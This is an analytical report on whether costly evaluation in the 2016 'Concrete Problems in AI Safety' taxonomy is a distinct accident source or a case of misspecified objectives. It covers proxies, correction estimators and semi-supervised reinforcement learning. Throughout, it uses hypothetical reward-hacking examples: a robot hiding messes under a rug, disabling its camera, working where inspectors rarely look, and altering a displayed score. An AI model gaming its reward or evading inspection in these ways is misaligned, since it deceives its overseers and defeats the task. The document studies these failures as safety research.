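# Costly evaluation in AI safety: a separate source of accidents or a misspecified objective?

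## The three sources of accidents in the 2016 paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists three sources of accidents in machine learning: a wrong objective, costly evaluation and faulty learning. Evaluation is costly when designers have a correct way to judge a system's behaviour but can use it on only a small part of what the system does. For example, a person can tell whether a robot cleaned an office well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that for every attempt from which the robot learns. Designers instead train the robot on something easier to measure, such as the amount of dirt that a camera detects. A robot that learns to minimize visible dirt arguably has a wrong objective, so it is unclear whether costly evaluation is a separate source of accidents.

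The paper came out in June 2016, and its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on immediately, while public discussion of AI accidents at the time focused on superintelligent machines. They describe an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system failed at that task in a harmful way. They sorted accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the problems with real-world cases, still introduces this scheme as a "commonly cited taxonomy".

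### Reward, objective and proxy

Many of the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, a class of methods in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent's policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, picks an action, and a reward function R assigns a number to that action in that situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

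V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, s_t and a_t are the state of the environment and the action at step t, and E is an average over all possible random outcomes. Amodei and colleagues illustrate their problems with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. The state would cover the rooms and whatever lies on the floors and desks, the actions would be movements of the robot's arms and wheels, and the reward might be one point for each mess removed.

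A reward scores a single step. An objective, or objective function, is the quantity that training as a whole optimizes. In reinforcement learning, this is the expected total above. The term also applies to systems that take no actions in the world. In an interview that Conn published for the Future of Life Institute (2016, *Transcript*), Dario Amodei gave as examples the fraction of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly, and a Go program's probability of winning.

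A cleaning robot's designers have no such ready-made measure. They care about something closer to how happy the user would be with the office after looking at it in detail for a few hours. The *true objective* is the function that returns how happy the user would be, however much effort it takes to find out. A *full evaluation* is one use of that function on one piece of behaviour.

A *proxy*, or cheap signal, is a quantity that stands in for the true objective because designers can compute it on every training example and it tends to rise and fall with what they care about. Amodei and colleagues offer two for the robot: whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, and whether any dirt is visible on the floor. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) puts the relation in symbols, with R* for the true reward, R̂ for the proxy, and

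Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a)

for the gap between them when the agent takes action a in state s. Where the gap is large and positive, the proxy overrates the action. Sweeping a mess under the rug is an action of this kind. No dirt is visible afterwards, so R̂ is high, but a user who lifted the rug would be displeased, so R* is low. A policy that maximizes R̂ will favour such actions whenever they are easier than cleaning. Researchers call this reward hacking: scoring highly on the reward given in a way that defeats its purpose.

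### Three sources and five problems

Amodei and colleagues placed five research problems under their three sources and gave the robot a way to fail at each.

| Source | Problem | The cleaning robot's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | It disables its vision so that it finds no messes |
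| Costly evaluation | Scalable oversight | It throws out someone's belongings because it can rarely ask whose they are |
| Faulty learning | Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Faulty learning | Robustness to distributional shift | It cleans an office by methods that suited a factory floor |

The abstract has "scalable supervision" where most of the paper has "scalable oversight"; the two terms mean the same thing.

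An objective is wrong, by the paper's criterion, if maximizing it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The paper does not name this criterion, so this report calls it the *perfect-learning test*. Suppose a robot has practised in every possible office, drawn every correct inference, and found the policy with the highest possible score. If that policy still does harm, the fault must be in the objective, and an objective that fails the test in this way is *misspecified*. A reward for seeing no messes fails because a robot with its camera off scores perfectly, and further training only makes the robot more likely to learn to switch the camera off. A reward for moving a box across a room also fails, though less obviously. It leaves out the vase in the robot's path, so a perfect learner breaks the vase if doing so brings even a tiny advantage.

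Under faulty learning, by contrast, the designer has specified the correct formal objective, and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. The harm comes from insufficient or badly chosen data, or from a model too simple to represent what it needs to. For example, a correct reward would heavily penalize the robot for mopping an outlet. A robot that has never encountered an outlet cannot have learned this, and experimenting to find out could destroy it.

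The criterion for costly evaluation takes a different form, based on expense rather than on an ideal learner. The designer knows the correct objective function, or at least has a method of evaluating it, such as consulting a person about the situation at hand, but the method is too expensive to use often. Harm may then follow from "bad extrapolations from limited samples". Because having a method of evaluation is enough, the category is considerably wider and includes cases where nobody has written the objective down as a formula but someone can give the right answer when asked.

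In the paper's litter example, the robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone and put aside things that might, so it should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone. It could check by asking the people in the office whether they had lost anything. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said that asking about every object would give the right objective every time, but that no one could sell a robot that did so. He did not want questions every two minutes while it cleaned his house. The robot therefore has an *evaluation budget*, a limit on the number of full evaluations it can use in training, and has to work out the remaining cases from cues such as where people leave their things. Amodei was optimistic about this task, but he meant it as a parable about preferences with finer distinctions. He gave the example of a concert ticket, which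 is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow. A robot that had asked only about old receipts might conclude from true answers that all slips of paper are rubbish, and throw out both tickets.

Costly evaluation differs from a better-known difficulty called sparse reward. Murphy uses that term for a reward function that equals zero for almost all states and actions, so that the agent gets useful feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches some unknown goal. He presents it as a difficulty that can remain when the reward function is correct, which makes it resemble costly evaluation. But an agent with a sparse reward still receives its true score at every step, even though that score is nearly always zero, while an agent short of evaluations receives no true score for most of what it did.

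### Where the paper wavers

The abstract of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the main classification in its section 2 treat the three sources as separate, but the introduction divides the sources of accidents differently. It defines accidents as harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or commit "other machine learning-related implementation errors". This definition does not include the cost of evaluation.

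Near the end of section 2, the authors go further and divide all five problems into two groups: those that arise in the learning process and those that arise from having the wrong objective function. They put "reward hacking and side effects, and to a lesser extent scalable supervision" in the second group. The context makes this grouping weaker evidence of their view, since they were explaining how much earlier research each part of the paper would review and may have grouped the problems for convenience. Still, the grouping differs from their account only a page or so earlier, where they presented oversight as a separate source of accidents.

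Section 5, the paper's full treatment of oversight, matters more because it explains how the harm comes about. Designers don't have time to spend hours inspecting every training example, so they must train the agent on quicker approximations. These do not perfectly track what the designers care about, and the divergence "exacerbates" side effects and reward hacking. For instance, a full evaluation might penalize the broken vase, while a check for visible dirt would ignore it. Thorough oversight might also catch a trick that the quicker check rewards. In this account, the harm comes through side effects and reward hacking, which the paper classes under wrong objectives, and not through bad extrapolation from a few true answers. But the word "exacerbates" leaves open whether costly evaluation is a distinct cause that makes misspecification worse or one of the ways in which misspecification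 happens.

An example from the section on reward hacking shows how close the categories are. A designer notices that a robot's cleaning success is ordinarily proportional to how fast it uses supplies such as bleach. If rewarded for using bleach, the robot might pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being good once people make it a target, and therefore as a wrong objective. Visible dirt is a similar measure, since it also tracks success in ordinary conditions but not when the robot optimizes for it. The difference is that the designer chose the bleach measure because it looked like a good one, and the dirt check because it was what the budget allowed.

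Later in section 5, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" returns to the case of a correct objective that the agent seldom sees. It proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but the designers judge it on all of them. It also suggests combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy that the designers supply or the system learns. Costly evaluation also borders on faulty learning, since "limited samples" sounds much like the "insufficient" training data of that category. According to the section on safe exploration, asking a human to approve risky actions runs into the oversight problem too, because the agent may explore too much or too fast for anyone to check.

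Two of the paper's authors announced it within a day of each other, and their announcements explained the danger differently. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman mention that feedback from the user is very rare, but they attribute the accident risk to the divergence between cheap approximations and what people actually care about. Olah's summary of the problem in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) does not mention approximations. He writes that a system that gets human feedback needs to use it efficiently because asking too often would be annoying. Amodei gave both accounts in the August interview, a minute or two apart. He first said that the system has to extrapolate and might go wrong because it "hasn't really seen what the correct objective function is". When Baum, his interviewer, restated this as a system with good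 goals that struggles to fulfil them, Amodei agreed and then explained that he might need "some kind of cheaper proxy" for whether a human is happy, which could itself go wrong.

So the same heading covers designers who train on a few true evaluations and designers who train on as much as they want of a signal that is easier to obtain. The question is whether the difficulty of evaluation is a source of accidents distinct from a wrong objective.

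According to the *separate-source view*, costly evaluation can cause accidents even when the objective is correct. The robot that throws away a ticket for tomorrow's concert had the right objective but saw too few examples of how it applied. According to the *specification view*, training on an easily measured signal in place of an objective that is costly to evaluate is misspecification. A robot that learns to minimize visible dirt will hide messes whether its designers chose that measure to save on evaluation or out of carelessness. Part of the disagreement is about what the perfect-learning test assumes. "Infinite data" could mean unlimited full evaluations, which would remove the cost of evaluation from the thought experiment, or unlimited examples scored by the easily measured signal, which would make the robot perfect at minimizing visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues do not specify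 which they meant.

Later writers have classified costly evaluation both as a separate source of accidents and as a case of misspecification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the 2016 division and lists the cost of frequent evaluation separately from errors in specifying the objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a city that finds it too costly to monitor velocity on all its roads, monitors only the highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The paper counts the city's reward as misspecified.

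## Four ways a limited evaluation budget enters training

Designers who can fully evaluate only a few episodes must decide how to handle the rest, and their decision determines which objective the robot optimizes. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as cleaning the office once. Let U be the true objective and f the easily measured signal, each of which gives a whole episode a score between 0 and 1. The robot runs N episodes, and the evaluation budget covers n of them, with n much smaller than N. Every episode used in training needs a number, and there are four simple ways to supply one.

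| Design | Number for an inspected episode | Number for an uninspected episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap signal as reward | f | f |
| Evaluated episodes only | U | None: training skips the episode |
| Fitted model as reward | Û | Û |
| Missing recorded as zero | U | 0 |

Û is the prediction of a model that designers have fitted to the n inspected episodes.

In a policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

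g = (1/N) Σ xᵢ ∇log π(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is episode i, xᵢ is its number from the table, and ∇log π(τᵢ) is the direction of change that most increases the probability of that episode. Episodes with larger numbers therefore count for more. If each xᵢ were the true score of its episode, g would on average point in the direction that raises the expected true score fastest.

A design can miss that direction through *bias*, which is error that more samples do not remove, or through *variance*, which is error that shrinks with more samples. Both definitions depend on whether a sample is an episode, which takes the designers almost no time, or an evaluation, which takes them hours.

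The effect of each design is easiest to see with numbers. The following ones are an illustration, not data. A robot can clean honestly or hide the mess under a rug, and the two policies have these average scores:

| Policy | f | U | U − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaning | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Hiding the mess | 0.97 | 0.40 | −0.57 |

### The cheap signal as the reward

The simplest design records f for every episode and never uses U. With unlimited episodes, the learner settles on hiding, because hiding has an f of 0.97 and honest cleaning has 0.90. A small sample might favour honest cleaning by luck, so in this case more data makes the outcome worse. The error is a bias caused by the gap between f and U, which no number of episodes changes. The design fails the perfect-learning test for the same reason that a reward for using bleach does.

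Statisticians use the term imputation for the same mistake, treating a model's predictions as measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) compared imputation with sounder methods on several scientific problems, including estimating the fraction of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. Reliable labels come largely from field visits, which are too expensive for large areas, but a machine-learning model can classify satellite images of the whole forest. Imputation gave a narrow confidence interval that did not contain the true fraction, and more predictions would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Imputation also missed the true value in every other application in the paper.

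### Updates from evaluated episodes only

A cautious designer might instead discard every uninspected episode and update the policy on U alone, averaging over the n evaluated episodes. If inspectors choose these episodes at random, the update is unbiased and its variance falls in proportion to 1/n. Extra uninspected episodes do not reduce the variance. Amodei and colleagues treat this design as the baseline for semi-supervised reinforcement learning and expect it to learn very slowly.

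How slowly depends on how different the policies are. Suppose inspectors evaluate 20 episodes of each policy in the example. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of at most

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16

The true difference is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48, or about three standard errors. Honest cleaning would almost always rank first after twenty inspections per policy, but second after ten million readings of f.

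The policy the learner converges to depends on how the budget grows. If inspectors evaluate a fixed share of episodes, say 1%, then unlimited episodes bring unlimited evaluations, and an ideal learner reaches the best policy under U. If the budget stops at n evaluations, the learner has only the results from those n episodes. The design passes the perfect-learning test because infinite data would include infinitely many true scores. Any harm comes from having too few true scores, as with the robot that throws away tomorrow's concert ticket.

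This reasoning relies on random inspection, but in some tasks the agent's own actions determine whether anyone measures the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a coin worth little at the left end and a coin worth a lot at the right end. The agent starts near the left end. It receives the reward for any coin it collects, but it can observe that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms explore by optimism: they start with a high estimate for everything untried and lower it when the observed reward is smaller. In the corridor, an optimistic agent never pushes the button, because pushing it is penalized and both coins already have the highest possible estimate. It keeps taking the nearer coin without observing the reward, so it never revises its estimate of either coin, however many episodes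 it runs.

Parisi and colleagues avoid this problem by regularly sending the agent to whichever combination of situation and action it has tried least, whether or not that looks rewarding. They prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every combination, every reward is observable in at least one of them, and any reward the agent observes is the true one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) drops the requirement that every reward be observable somewhere. It replaces ordinary optimality with a minimax standard, the best result an agent can guarantee in the worst case.

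### A fitted model as the reward

Discarding most episodes is wasteful, so designers often fit a model to the n evaluations and use it to score every episode. The model might take camera footage from an episode as input, and it outputs Û, a prediction of what a full inspection would have found. Amodei and colleagues list this approach as supervised reward learning and suggest giving predicted scores less weight than known ones because they are less certain.

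With unlimited episodes the learner converges to the policy with the highest Û, which need not be the policy with the highest U. This error is bias with respect to episodes, because the same model scores all of them and adding more won't correct its mistakes. But much of the error is variance with respect to evaluations, since a different random set of n evaluations would have produced a model with different mistakes. A larger set would have produced a better model, and the error shrinks towards zero as the set grows if the model is flexible enough to represent U and the evaluations cover the behaviour that the policy goes on to produce.

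The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose that early in training the robot hides the mess once in 1,000 episodes, and inspectors evaluate 300 episodes at random. The chance that they see no hiding is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If they see none, the model learns only from honest cleaning, where less visible dirt probably meant a happier user. Nothing in its data distinguishes a clean floor from a mess under the rug, so it may give hiding a high score. The designers would then have fitted a model to U but ended up with something close to f.

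High average accuracy does not rule this out. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which an optimizer can learn to visit repeatedly. They write mainly about learned simulators, in which a policy trains before anyone uses it in the real world, but they treat reward hacking as the same kind of problem. Their remedy is to choose the model with the smallest worst-case error across policies:

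min over models M̂, max over policies π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real world and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator. In their experiments on control tasks, this approach reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the policy's success. Optimizing a policy against a fitted reward model raises the same danger, and researchers have measured how quickly the true score suffers.

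Whether a fitted model passes the perfect-learning test depends on what "infinite data" means. If it means infinitely many evaluations of every kind of behaviour, Û becomes equal to U and the design passes. If it means infinitely many episodes but a fixed set of evaluations, Û is a fixed objective that differs from U, and the design fails whenever the best policy under Û does harm. The ambiguity in the 2016 criterion therefore matters most for this design, which is also the most natural way to use a small budget.

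### Missing evaluations recorded as zero

Sometimes nobody decides how to treat an uninspected episode, and the training software records a zero. This may do little damage. If inspectors choose episodes at random with probability p, a policy's average recorded score is p times its true score. At p = 0.1, honest cleaning averages 0.088 and hiding averages 0.040, so honest cleaning still ranks higher. The zeros add variance, but an objective equal to one tenth of U has the same best policy as U and passes the perfect-learning test.

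A limited evaluation budget biases training once the robot's behaviour affects the chance of inspection. If uninspected episodes earn no reward, the learner maximizes the average of p(τ)U(τ), where p(τ) is the probability that someone inspects episode τ. Suppose inspectors look at half of the episodes in the lobby and 5% of those in the basement. Honest cleaning, which U scores at 0.88, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 in the lobby and 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.044 in the basement. Even hiding a mess in the lobby, which U scores at 0.40, earns 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, more than honest work in the basement. A robot that can choose where to work will clean the lobby and neglect the basement, although U gives honest cleaning the same score in both places. If the software records penalties instead of rewards, an uninspected episode looks as good as a flawless one, so the robot gains by working where nobody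 looks. The "absent supervisor" environment tests for this incentive. In both cases, unlimited episodes make the learner better at exploiting the bias.

The corridor with two coins shows the difference between a missing reward and a reward of zero. Parisi and colleagues give an unobserved reward its own symbol, ⊥, and still count the underlying reward towards the agent's goal. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, because the coin's reward counts whether or not the agent can observe it. If ⊥ were replaced with zero, a coin collected without pushing the button would count for nothing. The learner would then push the button if the coin's reward exceeded the penalty for pushing, and otherwise ignore both coins. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) states the goal the same way, as a sum that includes the actual environment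 reward even when the agent cannot observe it.

A more tempting variant combines f with occasional penalties. The robot earns f on every episode, and when an inspection shows that f exceeded the true score U, it loses the difference. Its average reward is then pU + (1 − p)f, a weighted mixture of the two objectives. In the example, honest cleaning averages 0.90 − 0.02p and hiding averages 0.97 − 0.57p, so hiding wins whenever the inspection rate p is below about 13%. It would therefore win if a random 10% of episodes were inspected, the share that Amodei and colleagues proposed for a first experiment on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner optimizes the wrong objective even though every inspection gives a true score.

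Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Pipelines*, trained a language model on a mixture of this kind to assemble workflows that turn questions into database queries. The slow reward came from running each workflow, for up to five minutes, and checking the result. With a fixed probability, they replaced this reward with another language model's judgement of whether the workflow was better than a baseline. Accuracy on one set of test questions was 82.71% with the slow reward alone, 85.10% when the judge replaced 10% of the rewards, and 80.30% when it replaced 30%. A second test set gave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to denser feedback and the loss to accumulating noise. A consistent bias in the judge could also have caused the loss, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The results show that a small amount of substitution can help,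 which is consistent with the fact that a mixture that is mostly U often has the same best policy as U.

### Correcting the cheap signal

The occasional penalty was too weak because it applied to only a tenth of the episodes. Multiplying it by ten, or in general by N/n, repairs the ranking. Each inspected episode then enters training as f + (N/n)(U − f), and each uninspected one as f. Averaged over all episodes, this gives a corrected estimate of a policy's true score:

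corrected score = (mean of f over all N episodes) + (mean of U − f over the n inspected episodes)

For a fixed policy and randomly chosen inspections, this estimate is unbiased. The first mean has an expected value of E[f]. The second has an expected value of E[U] − E[f], because the inspected episodes are a random sample. Their sum is therefore E[U] in expectation, however inaccurate f is. In the example, hiding gets 0.97 − 0.57 = 0.40 and honest cleaning gets 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. A learner that uses the corrected score has U as its objective, even though it observes U on very few episodes.

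Angelopoulos and colleagues call this approach prediction-powered inference, and they trace their estimate of the mean to the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. Their version leaves the inspected cases out of the first mean. The two terms are then independent and the variance is a simple sum:

variance = σ²(U − f)/n + σ²(f)/N

Here σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Since N is large, the second term is small and precision depends mostly on how much U − f varies. Without f, the variance would be σ²(U)/n, so using f saves evaluations when its errors vary less than U. If U − f has half the standard deviation of U, a quarter as many evaluations give about the same precision. In six applications, Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many true labels each method needed to establish a finding, and the correction saved between about 15% and 60% of them. It needed 21 labels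 instead of 35 for deforestation, and 189 instead of 449 for the share of galaxies with spiral arms.

A cheap signal unrelated to U would make matters worse, since subtracting it only adds variation. The usual safeguard is a weight λ on the signal:

λ × (mean of f) + (mean of U − λf)

The estimate ignores f at λ = 0 and applies the full correction at λ = 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if f is biased, and that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than that of an estimate from the true labels alone. The budget must still cover enough true labels, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many a study needs. It warns that counting predictions as true labels leads people to plan samples that are too small.

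The correction can also correct for errors in a fitted model, but Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that nobody used the inspected cases to build the predictor. A model usually fits its own training data better than new data, so checking Û against the inspections that produced it would understate its errors. Designers could set some inspections aside for checking, but that uses up part of a small budget. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a method that uses the same small set of labels for both fitting and correction. They found it consistently more powerful than splitting the labels.

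### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Applying the same correction to the update g, and not only to a policy's average score, turns it into a training method. *DeDPO* (2026), for example, uses a correction from causal inference to train image generators on cheap synthetic preferences. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, examined whether removing all the bias is worth the cost in variance. Their update has two adjustable weights. The weight *a* controls how fully the true labels correct the cheap ones, from 0 (cheap labels only) to 1 (full correction). If cheap labels are unlimited and the other weight takes its best value, the expected squared error of one update simplifies to

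error = (1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

B is the size of the bias in the update from cheap labels, and S is the part of the variance in the true labels that the cheap labels don't explain. At a = 1 the bias disappears, leaving an error of S/n. More cheap labels cannot reduce this error, because it depends only on the evaluation budget. The best weight is a = B²/(B² + S/n).

For example, if B² = 0.01 and S = 1, then with 50 evaluations the biased labels alone give an error of 0.01 and the unbiased method gives 0.02. The lowest error, about 0.007, comes from combining them with a weight of one third on the unbiased method. With 5,000 evaluations, the unbiased method's error falls to 0.0002 and its best weight rises to 0.98. A small budget can therefore give designers a sound statistical reason to train partly on the wrong objective.

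But that reason applies only to a single update. Random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while bias can keep pushing the policy in the same direction, and an optimizer may be able to exploit it. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee includes a persistent error from bias, and they describe a variant that removes it over time.

Their experiments mostly favour the compromise. In one, they trained a language model on grade-school maths problems, with a reliable check of the answers for some problems and only a noisy reward model for the rest. The model solved 72.1% of held-out problems when 5% of the training problems had the reliable check and 75.2% when 30% did, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with an unbiased method. In another experiment, they trained reward models on a few human preferences and many from a cheaper model. Simply pooling the two raised accuracy from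 66% to 71% when the cheaper model's labels matched human preferences 82% of the time, but lowered it to 55% when they matched only at chance. Their own method scored 71% even with the chance-level labels. Those labels contain no useful information about preferences, so part of the method's advantage must come from something else, perhaps from damping noisy updates.

### Why evaluations must keep pace with the policy

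The corrected estimate is unbiased for the policy that produced the inspected episodes, but training changes the policy. Suppose inspectors examine only honest cleaning, find an average U − f of −0.02, and keep applying that correction after the robot starts hiding the mess. Hiding then gets 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, compared with 0.88 for honest cleaning. The worse policy gets the higher estimate even though every inspection was accurate. More inspections of honest cleaning would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of −0.02 more precise.

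In their basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Frankel and colleagues satisfy it in the maths experiment by generating new answers from the current policy at every step. On some of the problems, the reliable check and the noisy reward model both score the new answers, which gives an up-to-date measure of the gap between their scores.

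Reweighting old evaluations takes less work than collecting new ones. An episode that the new policy produces twice as often as the old one can count double. Amodei and colleagues discuss this technique, called importance weighting, for systems that meet new conditions after training. They note that its variance becomes very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. Reweighting also cannot help if the old policy never hid the mess, because there are no inspections of that behavior to reweight.

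Rare behaviour is a problem even when the inspections are fresh. If the robot hides the mess once in 1,000 episodes, the chance that n random inspections include at least one case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about n = 3,000. At two hours each, those inspections would take about three years of full-time work. The corrected estimate remains unbiased, but it behaves badly in the meantime. With one inspection per 1,000 episodes and a fixed policy, the robot would hide the mess about 1,000 times, on average, before an inspector happened to catch it. Each of those episodes would enter training with a score of 0.97, above the average for honest cleaning. The one that the inspector caught would enter as 0.97 − 570, or about −569.

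Amodei and colleagues expected a semi-supervised cleaning robot to avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because doing so breaks the connection between the user's reaction and the real reward. The robot can learn this from evaluations only if some of them cover episodes in which it hides a mess. Such episodes are much easier to find when they are more common. If the robot hides the mess in one episode out of ten, 29 random inspections give a 95% chance of catching it.

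## The case for a separate source: learning from rare true evaluations

A robot that hides a mess once in 1,000 episodes will often get past a few hundred random inspections. The separate-source view rests on the possibility that designers can address this without changing the objective, by choosing better episodes to inspect or learning more from each inspection. Paul Christiano made the fullest argument for this view in an essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning dated 6 May 2016, the month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. Section 5 of that paper draws heavily on the essay. Christiano was proposing a research problem, not defending a classification of accidents, but his reasons also explain how a correct objective can still cause trouble when it can rarely be evaluated.

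### How semi-supervised reinforcement learning works

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent receives the true score U only for some episodes, which are called labelled. Its performance counts in the unlabelled episodes too, so a robot that cleans well only when it expects an inspection has failed at the task.

The agent can receive full evaluations at random, with a fixed chance per episode such as 1%, or it can request them for episodes it chooses, which is called active learning. Amodei and colleagues find active learning more interesting and want the agent to keep both the number of requests and total training time low. Requests could make rare behaviour much easier to catch. Suppose the robot's records include an episode in which dirt disappeared from the floor but nothing went into the bin. The robot can tell that this episode is unusual without knowing its score, and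 a single request would reveal the score. Random evaluations might have to cover thousands of episodes to include one such case.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) labels whole settings instead of single episodes. Designers can compute the reward in a small set of settings, such as a laboratory full of sensors, but not in a larger set where the policy must also succeed. The agent practises in both. This version is harder in one respect, because the settings without rewards may differ systematically from those with them, whereas randomly labelled episodes are representative of the rest.

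The baseline method discards the unlabelled episodes. It keeps U as the objective but learns slowly. Amodei and colleagues want a method that learns almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label. One way is to score the unlabelled episodes with a fitted model. Amodei and colleagues think this is feasible because many existing algorithms already fit something similar to reduce the variance of their updates.

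Active queries can make the predictor better with the same number of true evaluations. The agent would learn to notice events that seem important and ask what they were worth. In the video game Space Invaders, it might ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, and then ask about a bigger ship. A few such answers might reveal most of the scoring system.

Other methods use unlabelled episodes to learn about the environment. The value V of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. For an agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it satisfies

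V(s) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Only R requires a label, so the robot can learn which states follow which from any episode. If a few labelled episodes establish that a person slipping is very bad, the robot can learn from thousands of unlabelled ones how often a wet corridor leads to a fall, and so learn to dry the corridor. Amodei and colleagues suggest using the observed transitions either to update the values directly or to build a model of the environment for planning. Which states follow which does not depend on anyone's preferences, so using unlabelled data this way does not replace U with another objective.

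Section 5 of the paper also makes two proposals besides semi-supervised reinforcement learning. One is distant supervision, in which people give facts about many decisions at once, or rough hints about the right answers, instead of evaluating single decisions. In language processing, for example, people can tell a system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. For the office robot, a hint might be that about one loose paper in ten is worth keeping. The hint would not identify which papers to keep, but it would count against a robot that throws out all of them.

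The other proposal is hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent makes a small number of broad decisions, such as which room to clean next, and delegates the details to sub-agents. It can learn from rare true scores because it has few decisions to learn about. The sub-agents receive frequent synthetic rewards for completing the tasks they are given. But these rewards are proxies, and a sub-agent that maximizes one may not serve the goal of the agent that set it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and compare it with a human's worry about the top-level agent. Of their proposals, this one fits the separate-source view least well, since most of the system trains on something other than U.

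### The cheap signal as information

Christiano first argues that an easily obtained signal should inform the agent about what is good without defining what is good. If designers keep U as the reward and let the robot see the user's face, a smile matters only as far as it predicts U, whereas a smile used as the reward would count however the robot obtained it.

The two designs lead to different calculations. A robot for which the signal f is the definition maximizes E[f]. A robot for which it is information maximizes E[U], and its best guess about an unlabelled episode is

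E[U | f and everything else the robot observed]

"Everything else" includes the robot's own actions. In the earlier example, honest cleaning had an average f of 0.90 and an average U of 0.88, while hiding the mess had averages of 0.97 and 0.40. If the robot has received labels on both, it can learn that a clean-looking floor predicts a U of about 0.88 when it has emptied the dirt into the bin and about 0.40 when it has swept the dirt under a rug. Hiding the mess raises f by 0.07 but lowers the predicted U by 0.48, so a robot that chooses by predicted U will clean honestly instead.

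Amodei and colleagues describe this as finding proxies for the reward and learning when they hold. In their example, the robot starts with a few detailed evaluations and learns that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts them well. Later it learns that checking for visible dirt is even easier and usually good enough. Nobody has to decide in advance when to trust the dirt check, because the robot learns this by comparing it with better sources. It can then stop relying on the check in situations where they disagree.

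Their second reason for the robot not to hide a mess is that hiding it makes the user's reaction useless as information. Suppose there are two ways to tidy a desk, one of which scores 0.9 and the other 0.5, and the robot does not know which is which. If it picks at random, it averages 0.7. If it leaves its work in plain view, the user's reaction reveals the better method, and the robot can score 0.9 on later desks. If it arranges for the user to be pleased either way, its average stays at 0.7. For this reason Amodei and colleagues suggest that rare but reliable evaluation "may incentivize communication and transparency by the agent".

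The word "may" is justified because the robot in this example gains only on later desks, and many training methods reward a policy only for what happens within the current episode. Such a policy would have an incentive to keep the user informed only if the answer came early enough to improve the same episode. The first reason does not have this limitation, but it requires some labels on episodes in which the robot hid something.

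A proposed experiment with Atari games would test whether an agent treats the score displayed on the screen as its goal or as evidence of its real score. The agent can see the display throughout the game but receives its real score directly only a few times, so it should learn to read the display and rely on it almost entirely. The experimenters could then let the agent change the displayed number without changing the real score. An agent whose goal is a high displayed score would do this, but one that uses the display as evidence would have no reason to, because a tampered display no longer indicates the real score.

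### Why a costly objective can be easier to design

Christiano's second argument is that an objective is easier to design if evaluating it can take a lot of time and effort. A signal computed on every episode has to be quick, and it must give sensible scores to whatever behaviour training produces, including tricks that nobody has thought of. If a cleaning robot is rewarded when no dirt is visible, the reward needs a correction for dirt hidden under rugs, then one for dirt hidden in cupboards, and then one for a robot that blocks its own camera. Each correction also has to run automatically.

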